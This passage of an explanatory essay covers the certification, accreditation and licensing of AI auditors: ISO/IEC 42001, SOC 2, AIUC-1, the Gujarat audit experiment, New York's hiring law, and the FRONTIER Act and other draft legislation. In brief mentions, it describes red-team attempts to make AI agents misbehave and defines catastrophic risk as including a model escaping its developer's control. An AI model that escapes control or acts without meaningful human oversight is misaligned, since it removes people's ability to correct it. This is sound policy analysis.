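| Who checks the certifier | An accreditation body, which reads files and watches audits | Nobody has to |
| If audits are too short | The accreditation body can suspend or withdraw accreditation | The customer can complain to the firm or go to court |
| Recognition abroad | Other accreditation bodies may recognise it under their mutual arrangements | It depends on the firm's reputation |

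BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers when it published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006. It noted that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that AI developers provide many of these services themselves. BSI sells both the standard and the audits, so it benefits if buyers insist on accreditation, but its concern about independence is still fair.

An unaccredited certificate can still be sound. Accreditation bodies want to watch real audits before they accredit a certifier, so many certifiers start without accreditation. LRQA, a large British certifier, launched its ISO/IEC 42001 service in June 2025, according to FM Business Daily's *LRQA expands digital trust capabilities with ISO 42001 certification* (2025), and UKAS was still assessing it that September. The same auditors may have used the same procedures before and after LRQA was accredited. But a customer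 who bought early had to rely on the firm's word, and a firm that never applies can keep selling certificates without any outside check.

### Who has been accredited

The American body ANAB opened its programme for accrediting ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers in January 2024. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* described demand as "enormous" and counted 15 certifiers that had applied. According to Sensiba, ANAB granted its first accreditation in September 2024, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. The earliest accredited certifiers therefore qualified without the final AI-specific rules. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists ISO/IEC 42006 and a rule of ANAB's own among its requirements.

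Certifiers whose accreditation had become public by the end of July 2026 include:

- Under ANAB: Schellman, Sensiba, DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026), Perry Johnson Registrars and BSI.
- Under UKAS: BSI, LRQA and ISOQAR, whose accreditation Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported in March.
- Under RvA, the Dutch accreditation body: BSI.

O'Bannon (2026) reported in July, in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, that the accounting firm Aprio had also gained accreditation. A certifier can lose its accreditation, so buyers should check the accreditation body's own records. ANAB's *Management Systems Certification Bodies Directory* lists accredited, suspended and withdrawn certifiers separately.

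BSI took part in a UKAS pilot for the new standard. UKAS set up a committee to define good certification in this field and hired technical specialists. By September 2025, UKAS was watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. It listed BSI as one of seven certifiers close to accreditation and had twelve more applications in progress.

BSI was certifying companies, including KPMG Australia, before UKAS accredited it. UKAS assessed BSI's technical ability and management system during and after the pilot, then made it the first certifier with UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB accredited BSI in March 2026, and BSI (2026) announced that it was the first certifier in the world to hold accreditation from ANAB, UKAS and RvA. Holding all three helps BSI sell to customers who prefer a familiar accreditation body. The three accreditations are weaker evidence of quality than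 three independent tests would be, because all three bodies assess certifiers against largely the same standards.

The pilot has ended, but Calder could still apply to UKAS through the normal procedure. Sending its auditors on a course would not be enough to make Calder an accredited certifier. TRECCERT, for example, has ANAB accreditation to certify individuals as ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors, but its certificates don't accredit their employers.

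### The accountants' route

American software companies often give customers a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's opinion on whether the company's controls meet a set of criteria. A "Type 2" report covers how well those controls worked over a period of months. It also describes the accountant's tests and any failures, so a customer learns much more from it than from a one-page certificate.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the SOC 2 criteria. Licensed, independent accountants use them to assess controls over information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The accountants must also follow their profession's standards for this kind of work. In peer review, other accountants periodically check a sample of each firm's engagements. The AICPA is revising the criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon,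 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

None of this qualifies an accountant to test an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The AICPA therefore joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in October 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Their offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents.

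AIUC-1 includes tests of behaviour. Fieldguide (2026), whose audit software has an AIUC-1 certificate, describes thousands of attempts, based on real incidents, to make an agent misbehave, with new tests at least every quarter. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't have to produce this kind of evidence. But a buyer can learn little from the number of tests without also knowing how many failures the standard allows and how closely the tests resemble the agent's real work.

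Different organisations qualify the assessors for each document:

| Document | Who does the assessment | Who qualifies the assessor | Where that authority comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certifier | An accreditation body | Government appointment or market acceptance, plus peer evaluation |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | A state licensing board, with peer review by other accountants | State law and the profession's rules |
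| AIUC-1 certificate | A firm approved by AIUC | AIUC | AIUC's ownership of the scheme |

One firm can hold all three permissions. Sensiba, an accounting firm that ANAB has accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, announced in November 2026 that it was also "fully accredited" for AIUC-1 (Sensiba, 2026). "Accredited" means something different in each case, because ANAB must follow an international standard and undergo peer evaluation, whereas AIUC approves firms to apply rules that it wrote itself.

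AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, according to Schellman, another firm that carries out AIUC-1 audits. This gives it a reason to be strict, since it could lose money on claims if it insured agents that had passed a weak test. But it also gains from having more certified customers, and the risk of claims gives it little reason to be strict if certified companies buy little insurance.

Accountants and technical testers each have a commercial interest in how buyers define competence. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the AICPA that promotes assurance led by accountants. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, takes a more balanced view, although her firm sells all of these services. She argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and can be attacked, while assurance professionals know how to judge controls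 and evidence. Neither background, in her view, qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Her argument supports mixed teams, and it means that a buyer should ask who ran the technical tests even if a respected accounting firm signed the report.

### Do process certificates reward paperwork?

Stage two largely tests whether a company follows its own policies. A company with modest policies may therefore pass more easily than one that set itself demanding targets and missed a few. Good technical writers can also make a weak engineering team look organised, especially if the auditors have only a few days. In Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*, Schellman says its staff are "not check-the-box auditors", which may be true, but a certificate from a less thorough audit would look much the same.

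The usual defence of certifying a company's processes is that they last longer than any version of its model. If the X-ray company releases an update every month, a laboratory's test in January is good evidence about that month's model but much poorer evidence about December's. Suppose the company must test every update on images from five hospitals and can't release one that misses more than 4% of tumours. That rule protects patients all year if staff follow it, and an auditor can check whether they do by asking for the test reports.

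This defence works only for companies whose procedures include such tests and limits. A company whose procedure merely requires "appropriate testing" could receive the same certificate if its auditors were lenient. Certifiers must keep most of their findings confidential, which also makes it hard for researchers to learn whether certified companies have fewer failures than others. A hospital choosing X-ray software should therefore ask for the release procedure and the latest test results as well as the certificate.

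Quarterly testing, as in AIUC-1, gives buyers more recent evidence of how a system behaves. But a company that updates its model every month can release two or more versions between tests, and customers then depend on the company's own release checks.

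## Can an auditor be impartial when the audited company pays?

The company that makes the X-ray software chooses its own certifier, agrees the audit dates with it and pays it. If the audit goes badly, the company can hire a different firm next time. The ISO/IEC impartiality rules bar Calder from auditing its own advice, but they allow this arrangement.

### What a strict report costs the auditor

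Suppose Calder charges the X-ray company £50,000 a year and hopes to keep it as a client for three more years. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Calder's auditor finds a serious fault. If Calder reports it, there is a 30% chance that the company will move to another certifier, so the expected loss is:

0.30 × 3 × £50,000 = £45,000

If Calder hides the fault and somebody finds out, it will lose £500,000 in compensation, legal costs and departing clients. Reporting the fault costs it £45,000, which is 9% of that. Looking only at the money, Calder does better by hiding the fault if the chance of exposure is below 9%. If it puts the chance at 5%, hiding the fault costs it an expected £25,000.

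| Change to the example | Expected loss from a strict report | Cost of exposure | Leniency pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £45,000 | £500,000 | 9% |
| Heavier penalties double the cost of exposure | £45,000 | £1,000,000 | 4.5% |
| Calder has only £200,000 to lose | £45,000 | £200,000 | 22.5% |
| A six-year contract is up for renewal | £90,000 | £500,000 | 18% |
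| Calder also sells the client £100,000 of other services a year | £135,000 | £500,000 | 27% |
| A regulator assigns the auditor at random | £0 | £500,000 | It never pays |

Heavier penalties help only if the auditor can pay them. A £1 million fine deters a small firm no more than a £200,000 fine if either would bankrupt it.

Long contracts have a mixed effect on impartiality. If the client can't cancel a six-year contract, Calder can be strict in the early years without risking its fees. But when the contract comes up for renewal, Calder stands to lose six years of fees instead of three. A long contract removes the temptation to be lenient only if the law also forbids renewal.

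Re-checks raise the chance that a lenient audit is exposed. If an inspector repeats one audit in five and finds every hidden fault, that chance is at least 20%, and leniency costs Calder an expected £100,000. If the inspector finds only half of the hidden faults, the expected cost falls to £50,000, barely more than the cost of a strict report.

Random assignment reduces the cost of strictness to zero because the client can't punish Calder by leaving. It could still offer a bribe.

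The example assumes that exposure costs the auditor money straight away, but a French court found TÜV Rheinland negligent over the PIP implants more than a decade after the scandal broke. It also leaves out the money a lenient auditor saves by skipping tests and the new clients that its reputation for leniency may attract.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different way of hiring auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a firm they chose and paid. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator.

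The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

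The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that firm.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the tests and left a modest profit.
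- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise re-checks at some of the factories in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where a factory would look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all the pollutants, they had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

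The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported compliance much less often under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Duflo and colleagues cite an argument from psychology that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, though, the same firms became more honest when the incentives changed. But many of them had apparently been making up numbers, which people do knowingly. An auditor who convinces herself that ambiguous evidence favors the client may respond less to a bonus.

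About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which usually threatened closure or cut off the electricity when a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for small breaches. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. With the most extreme readings capped, the fall was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

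The researchers tested the four parts together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. The bonus may have had an effect of its own, because reported pollution at factories in the new system jumped just as the bonus began, even though their actual pollution was probably falling. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

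### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, two engineers who put the same instrument in the same chimney could expect similar readings, although smoke changes from day to day. A re-check of an AI system can be even more exact, because an inspector with the same model version and test data can repeat the auditor's test and compare the results.

The difficulty comes earlier, when the auditor decides what to measure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives the example of New York City's law on hiring tools, which leaves auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Such an auditor can be lenient without making up any results. If Calder tests the X-ray program only on clear images from new scanners, an inspector who repeats the test will get the same excellent result.

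The inspector would have to choose different images to catch that kind of leniency. But then two honest testers might get different results, and it would be unfair to cut one tester's pay for that. It could also teach auditors to run the most conventional test and avoid looking for unusual faults. Gujarat's bonus worked because the re-check gave a reasonable estimate of the true pollution level. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a narrow measure on data a regulator had chosen, such as the share of tumours missed in a fixed set of X-rays developers had never seen.

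Better audits reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator punished the worst offenders. New York's hiring law does not tie penalties to audit results.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates automated tools that score or screen people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

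The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. If a tool picks 30% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8.

The law defines an independent auditor as someone who exercises objective and impartial judgement in the audit. Three groups of people can't qualify:

- people who work for the employer or for the vendor that made or distributes the tool
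- people who have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, wherever they work now
- people with a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the employer or the vendor

The department lets a vendor arrange an audit of its own tool, so an audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest. The definition would therefore not address Calder's 9%. It also doesn't require the auditor to know anything about statistics or hiring. The department doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

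Auditors and their clients also have a lot of freedom in choosing the data. They can limit it to one region or period, as long as the summary explains where it came from. A hospital using the tool for the first time could rely on an audit based entirely on other employers' applicants, even if those employers were hiring shop assistants. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, for which the department has set no requirements. The law doesn't require the employer to act on the results, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

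Few employers seem to have published an audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices for candidates. These figures don't show how many of the others broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and the employer initially decides whether its tool does so. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law.

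The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement of the AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT services company.

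The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is weak evidence of good behaviour because applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

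The chance of exposure for an auditor in New York has therefore probably been well below 9%. An employer who didn't want a strict audit could also publish nothing, which was easier than finding a lenient auditor.

### The allegations against Delve

A strict report can sometimes put more than one client's fees at risk. Many software companies use a compliance platform to collect the evidence for a SOC 2 report, and the platform may also introduce them to an auditor. Suppose a platform sends Calder forty small clients a year, each paying £5,000. If a strict report carried a 30% chance of losing three years of that business, worth £600,000, it would cost Calder an expected £180,000. If being caught would cost Calder the same £500,000 as before, leniency would be more profitable as long as the chance of being caught was below 36%.

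In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claimed to be a former client, accused one such platform, Delve, of faking compliance. Two MIT students had founded the company in 2023, and investors had valued it at $300 million, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company produced fake evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that "certification mills" then approved the reports without proper checks. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds an allegation that different clients received identical audit reports.

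Delve denies the allegations and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. It also argues that it is not an auditor, since independent firms review the evidence and issue the reports. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a blog post quoted by Infinity Compliance. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news service, reports that the founders called the leaked material a mixture of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, and blamed a malicious attacker who had bought Delve's services under false pretences. Delve also dropped some of the audit firms it worked with and offered customers free re-audits.

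Several clients said they were moving to competitors, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped the company. These reactions are not evidence that the reports were false, and according to Corporate Compliance Insights, the allegations remain unproven.

Delve's defence also raises the question of who is responsible when a platform gathers the evidence and an auditor signs the report, since each can blame the other if something goes wrong. Under the accountants' professional standards, whoever signs is responsible for exercising independent judgement, regardless of the software.

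The AICPA has since changed how its peer reviewers check SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert in which the AICPA advised reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as unreasonably fast audits, they may compare about five files from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that nobody adapted the audit to the client. The article doesn't mention Delve, but this check would help with the kind of problem DeepDelver alleged, because a copied report can look good when read on its own.

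### Five remedies

**Assignment by a regulator** deals most directly with the client's power to punish a strict auditor. The regulator needs staff to run the system and must set a fair price. The main objection for AI is that good auditors are scarce and specialised, so a random draw could send the X-ray company a firm that understands only chatbots. The regulator could draw from a shortlist of qualified firms, but with only two firms on the list, the company would soon know both well. Each new auditor also has to spend time learning how the client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this takes a long time.

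Under a levy, companies would pay into a fund that pays the auditors. Honest audits might cost much more than current ones, as they did in Gujarat, and the increase would be hardest on small companies. A levy also does little if companies still choose their auditors, since lenient firms will still get more work. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show whether companies would accept a levy, because research funds paid its auditors.

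**Rotation** limits how long an auditor can depend on one client. In the example, a certifier with one year left would risk an expected £15,000 by being strict, and the break-even point would fall to 3%. However, each new auditor starts without knowing the system, which is a serious drawback when the software is complicated. Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit, but its auditors still reported false readings, perhaps because a reputation for leniency helped them win the next client. In 2002 the United States considered compulsory rotation for the auditors of listed companies but did not adopt it, despite support from three former heads of its financial regulator.

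**A ban on advisory work** removes the extra income in the table's fifth row, which would lower the break-even point from 27% to 9%. Companies then have to pay two firms to learn about the same system, and in a small field the ban may keep some of the best experts out of auditing. It is still the easiest of the five to justify, because nobody should audit their own advice. But the audited company still pays the audit fee, so the ban can't be the only safeguard.

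**Inspection of auditors** is the only one of the five that directly raises the chance that a bad audit is exposed. A 2002 law created an outside inspector with powers to investigate and fine American auditors of listed companies. Journal of Accountancy reports that the inspector's 2025 reviews found significantly fewer audits with insufficient evidence than those of 2024. Auditors may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient or picked easier cases. Inspection costs money, and somebody also has to check the inspectors, as New York's Comptroller did when it looked again at the 32 companies.

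Some auditors would stay honest without any of this. Lenders, insurers and hospitals may pay more for a report from a strict firm, and Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But this works only when the people who rely on the report can tell strict auditors from lenient ones. A company that needs a certificate only to meet a formal requirement has little reason to pay extra.

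Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depended on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and share it with the factory, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors were not assigned at random. Nobody has tested a cheaper selection of these measures on AI auditors, so a government that adopted only one would be guessing at its effect. Vendors would also have to keep the exact model and data that the auditor tested, because otherwise an inspector who arrives six months later to re-check the audit may find that both have gone.

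## Should governments license the auditors of the most advanced AI models?

A licence would let a government turn away auditors who lack the necessary skills and strike off those who do poor work. New York City has neither power over its bias auditors, even if they know nothing about statistics. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a licence in June for auditors of the most advanced AI models. It would make large developers hire licensed auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs).

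### How an auditor would get a licence

The June draft covers a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. If Calder opened an office in Washington and hired specialists in cyberattacks and biological weapons to audit such companies, it would apply for a license to the Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department would run.

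Under section 112 of the draft, Calder must submit a plan that explains:

- the benchmarks and methods it would use to judge a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards
- how it would check that the developer complies with the law
- how it would prescribe corrections and verify that the developer had made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models change

Before granting a licence, the Director must find that Calder is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models Calder audits reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A risk is catastrophic if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, or if property damage could exceed $1 billion. The model must cause the harm by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime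 without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

This is much more than UKAS asks of a certifier. UKAS checks whether Calder can apply a standard competently, while the Director would have to conclude that Calder's methods will keep models acceptably safe. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still "notoriously difficult". If the Director read the requirement literally, they might never license anyone, but a loose reading would give official backing to methods that nobody has shown to work.

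The draft defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a hypothetical model would bring $40 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but if it is one in a hundred, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Two auditors could agree on every test result and still disagree about which probability is closer to the truth.

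### What a licensed auditor would do

Developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the law's enactment and undergo an audit every six months after that, with continuous monitoring in between. The Director could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident or to check an earlier auditor's findings.

The developer must give the IVO prompt access to unredacted documents, staff, systems and anything else the IVO reasonably needs. The developer may impose security rules and limit access to protect trade secrets, but the limits must be narrow, and the IVO must describe any important ones in its report. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who can't see enough can only decline the audit. A developer that obstructed an IVO could be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

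In its report to the Director, the IVO assesses whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough, and recommends corrections. The partner in charge signs a statement that the report is accurate and complete, that the IVO was qualified and had no conflicts of interest, and that the audit followed the rules. If new information overturns an important finding, the IVO has seven days to tell the Director.

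An IVO that signed the report could not easily shift the blame to whoever gathered the evidence. But the draft prohibits only knowing misrepresentation, and the fines in section 112 apply to developers, so a careless auditor would mainly risk losing its licence.

The Director would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest, which must require each IVO to report where its money comes from and to check its staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The draft doesn't stop the developer from choosing and paying its auditor, so the incentives that made Calder's leniency profitable in the earlier example would remain.

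### How it could lose the licence

The Director would have to revoke Calder's licence after finding, among other things, that:

- its plan was materially misleading, or it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
- a change had compromised its independence from the industry
- a model it had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation
- new technology had made its methods obsolete
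- it had failed to meet its obligations under the law

The rule on failed models holds auditors responsible for results. Under a similar rule, TÜV Rheinland would have lost its designation because PIP's implants were dangerous, even if no one had proved its auditors negligent. The rule would discourage auditors from approving a model they had doubts about, but it could also punish an IVO that had found the fault and warned the developer.

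The draft protects IVOs from most lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection there might be no applicants, because few firms could pay for, or insure against, a disaster costing billions. But it also reduces how much an auditor could lose by being lenient. If immunity cut the cost of exposure for Calder from £500,000 to £200,000, its break-even point would rise from 9% to 22.5%.

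### What the FRONTIER Act changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) turned part of the June draft into a separate bill. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill aims to set a uniform national standard that focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models.

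| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues licences | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| What the IVO examines | Legal compliance and the adequacy of safeguards | The adequacy of safeguards |
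| When the duty begins | One year after enactment | One year after Commerce first licenses an IVO that has room for a client |
| What the public sees | Summaries of findings across audits | A summary and a redacted copy of each report |
| Warning of an imminent catastrophe | To the Attorney General within seven days | To the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |

The bill also creates a second kind of audit, for which the auditor needs no licence. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire an outsider every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The largest developers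 need both audits.

This division makes sense. An experienced auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does. Fewer auditors have the skills to judge whether those tests would detect a model that could help someone make a virus more contagious, and the licence applies to that work.

The sponsors also fixed two faults in the June draft. An IVO can now keep its licence after a model fails if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. Developers also no longer face a deadline that could arrive before any licensed auditor exists. The June draft set no date for writing the licensing rules, while the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write them.

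The new timetable has its own weakness. If Commerce never licenses an IVO, no developer has to hire one, but licensing a single firm starts the deadline for every very large developer, even if that firm can take only one client.

Applicants must now describe their staff's technical qualifications and name any subcontractors. An IVO can hire a specialist laboratory for part of the work but remains fully responsible for the report. Subcontracting should help a firm that knows cybersecurity well but employs no biologists. The bill keeps the protection from lawsuits.

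IVO findings could also have faster consequences. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would let Commerce act on the worst findings, as Gujarat's regulator did. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

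### What the states are doing

California has gone furthest in setting up official approval of AI auditors, but it doesn't require developers to use the system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes it as a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

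The state's Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs, but it has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies they audit. IVOs may charge those companies market rates as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

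The legal benefit for an audited developer is small. If somebody sues the developer over harm caused by its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could present the audit as evidence of care, although the victim could still argue that it missed the fault.

In an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill, a commission would have set both a minimum compliance standard and an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In the final law, the agency identifies standards with help from working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology best, but their employers would benefit from criteria that are easy to meet.

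Newsom also approved a compulsory measure, AB 1405. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out "covered" AI audits in California, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must pay a fee, display their registration number in advertisements and avoid relationships that would impair their independence, though accountants who meet certain conditions can follow their own profession's independence rules instead. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders from the register.

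Registration is weaker than a licence because it apparently involves no test of skill, but it identifies auditors and lets the state remove dishonest ones. A California buyer who wants evidence of competence will also have to look for an IVO designation.

Measures in other states range from research to legal duties. Virginia's SB 384 provides for a study and does not approve auditors, require audits or give developers legal protection. Connecticut chose a pilot. New York's A11636 is a bill and creates no duties unless it becomes law. Illinois has made audits mandatory under SB 315.

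The FRONTIER Act could override some of these state measures. Trahan's office says the Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and lists the Illinois law among those it targets. California's SB 813 would probably survive because it places no duty on developers. AB 1405 might also survive because it regulates auditors.

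### Anthropic's alternative

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the evaluators would not need a licence.

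Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a developer could pay its evaluator if the fee didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The harm would also have to be more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

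Some of these terms also appear in the FRONTIER Act, including the 72 hours, the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and the ban on fees that depend on results. The main difference for auditors is that the FRONTIER Act allows only firms whose methods the government has approved to judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. In Anthropic's version, registered evaluators would assess even the largest developers without needing the government to approve their methods.

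Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft AI bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of its safety concerns. He adds that it could forestall stronger regulation and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes Anthropic as "on the defensive".

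Anthropic replied that the bill reflects proposals it has promoted openly since June, and called them "sensible policies" that Congress should adopt. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Stanciuc reports that the company admitted the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Hashim's criticism of the blocking power also applies partly to the FRONTIER Act, because the act's emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue an order before the developer challenges it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would first have to convince a court, and a dangerous model might stay in use during the case. A developer could reply that a mistaken order might cost it billions before any hearing.

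Anthropic's draft would increase the supply of auditors sooner, because evaluators could start work as soon as they registered, without waiting for officials to write licensing rules and approve methods that are still changing. That would be a good reason to begin with registration, but it becomes weaker once the government can tell good auditors from bad ones.

### The case for a licence

A developer chooses its auditor, and the people most at risk from a catastrophe have no say. A hospital that distrusts one certifier can buy from a company that uses another, but nobody can avoid a pandemic that way. Letting buyers judge auditors by reputation therefore protects the public poorly, even if the buyers are careful. Reputations also take years to form, and a single failure could be the disaster the audit was supposed to prevent.

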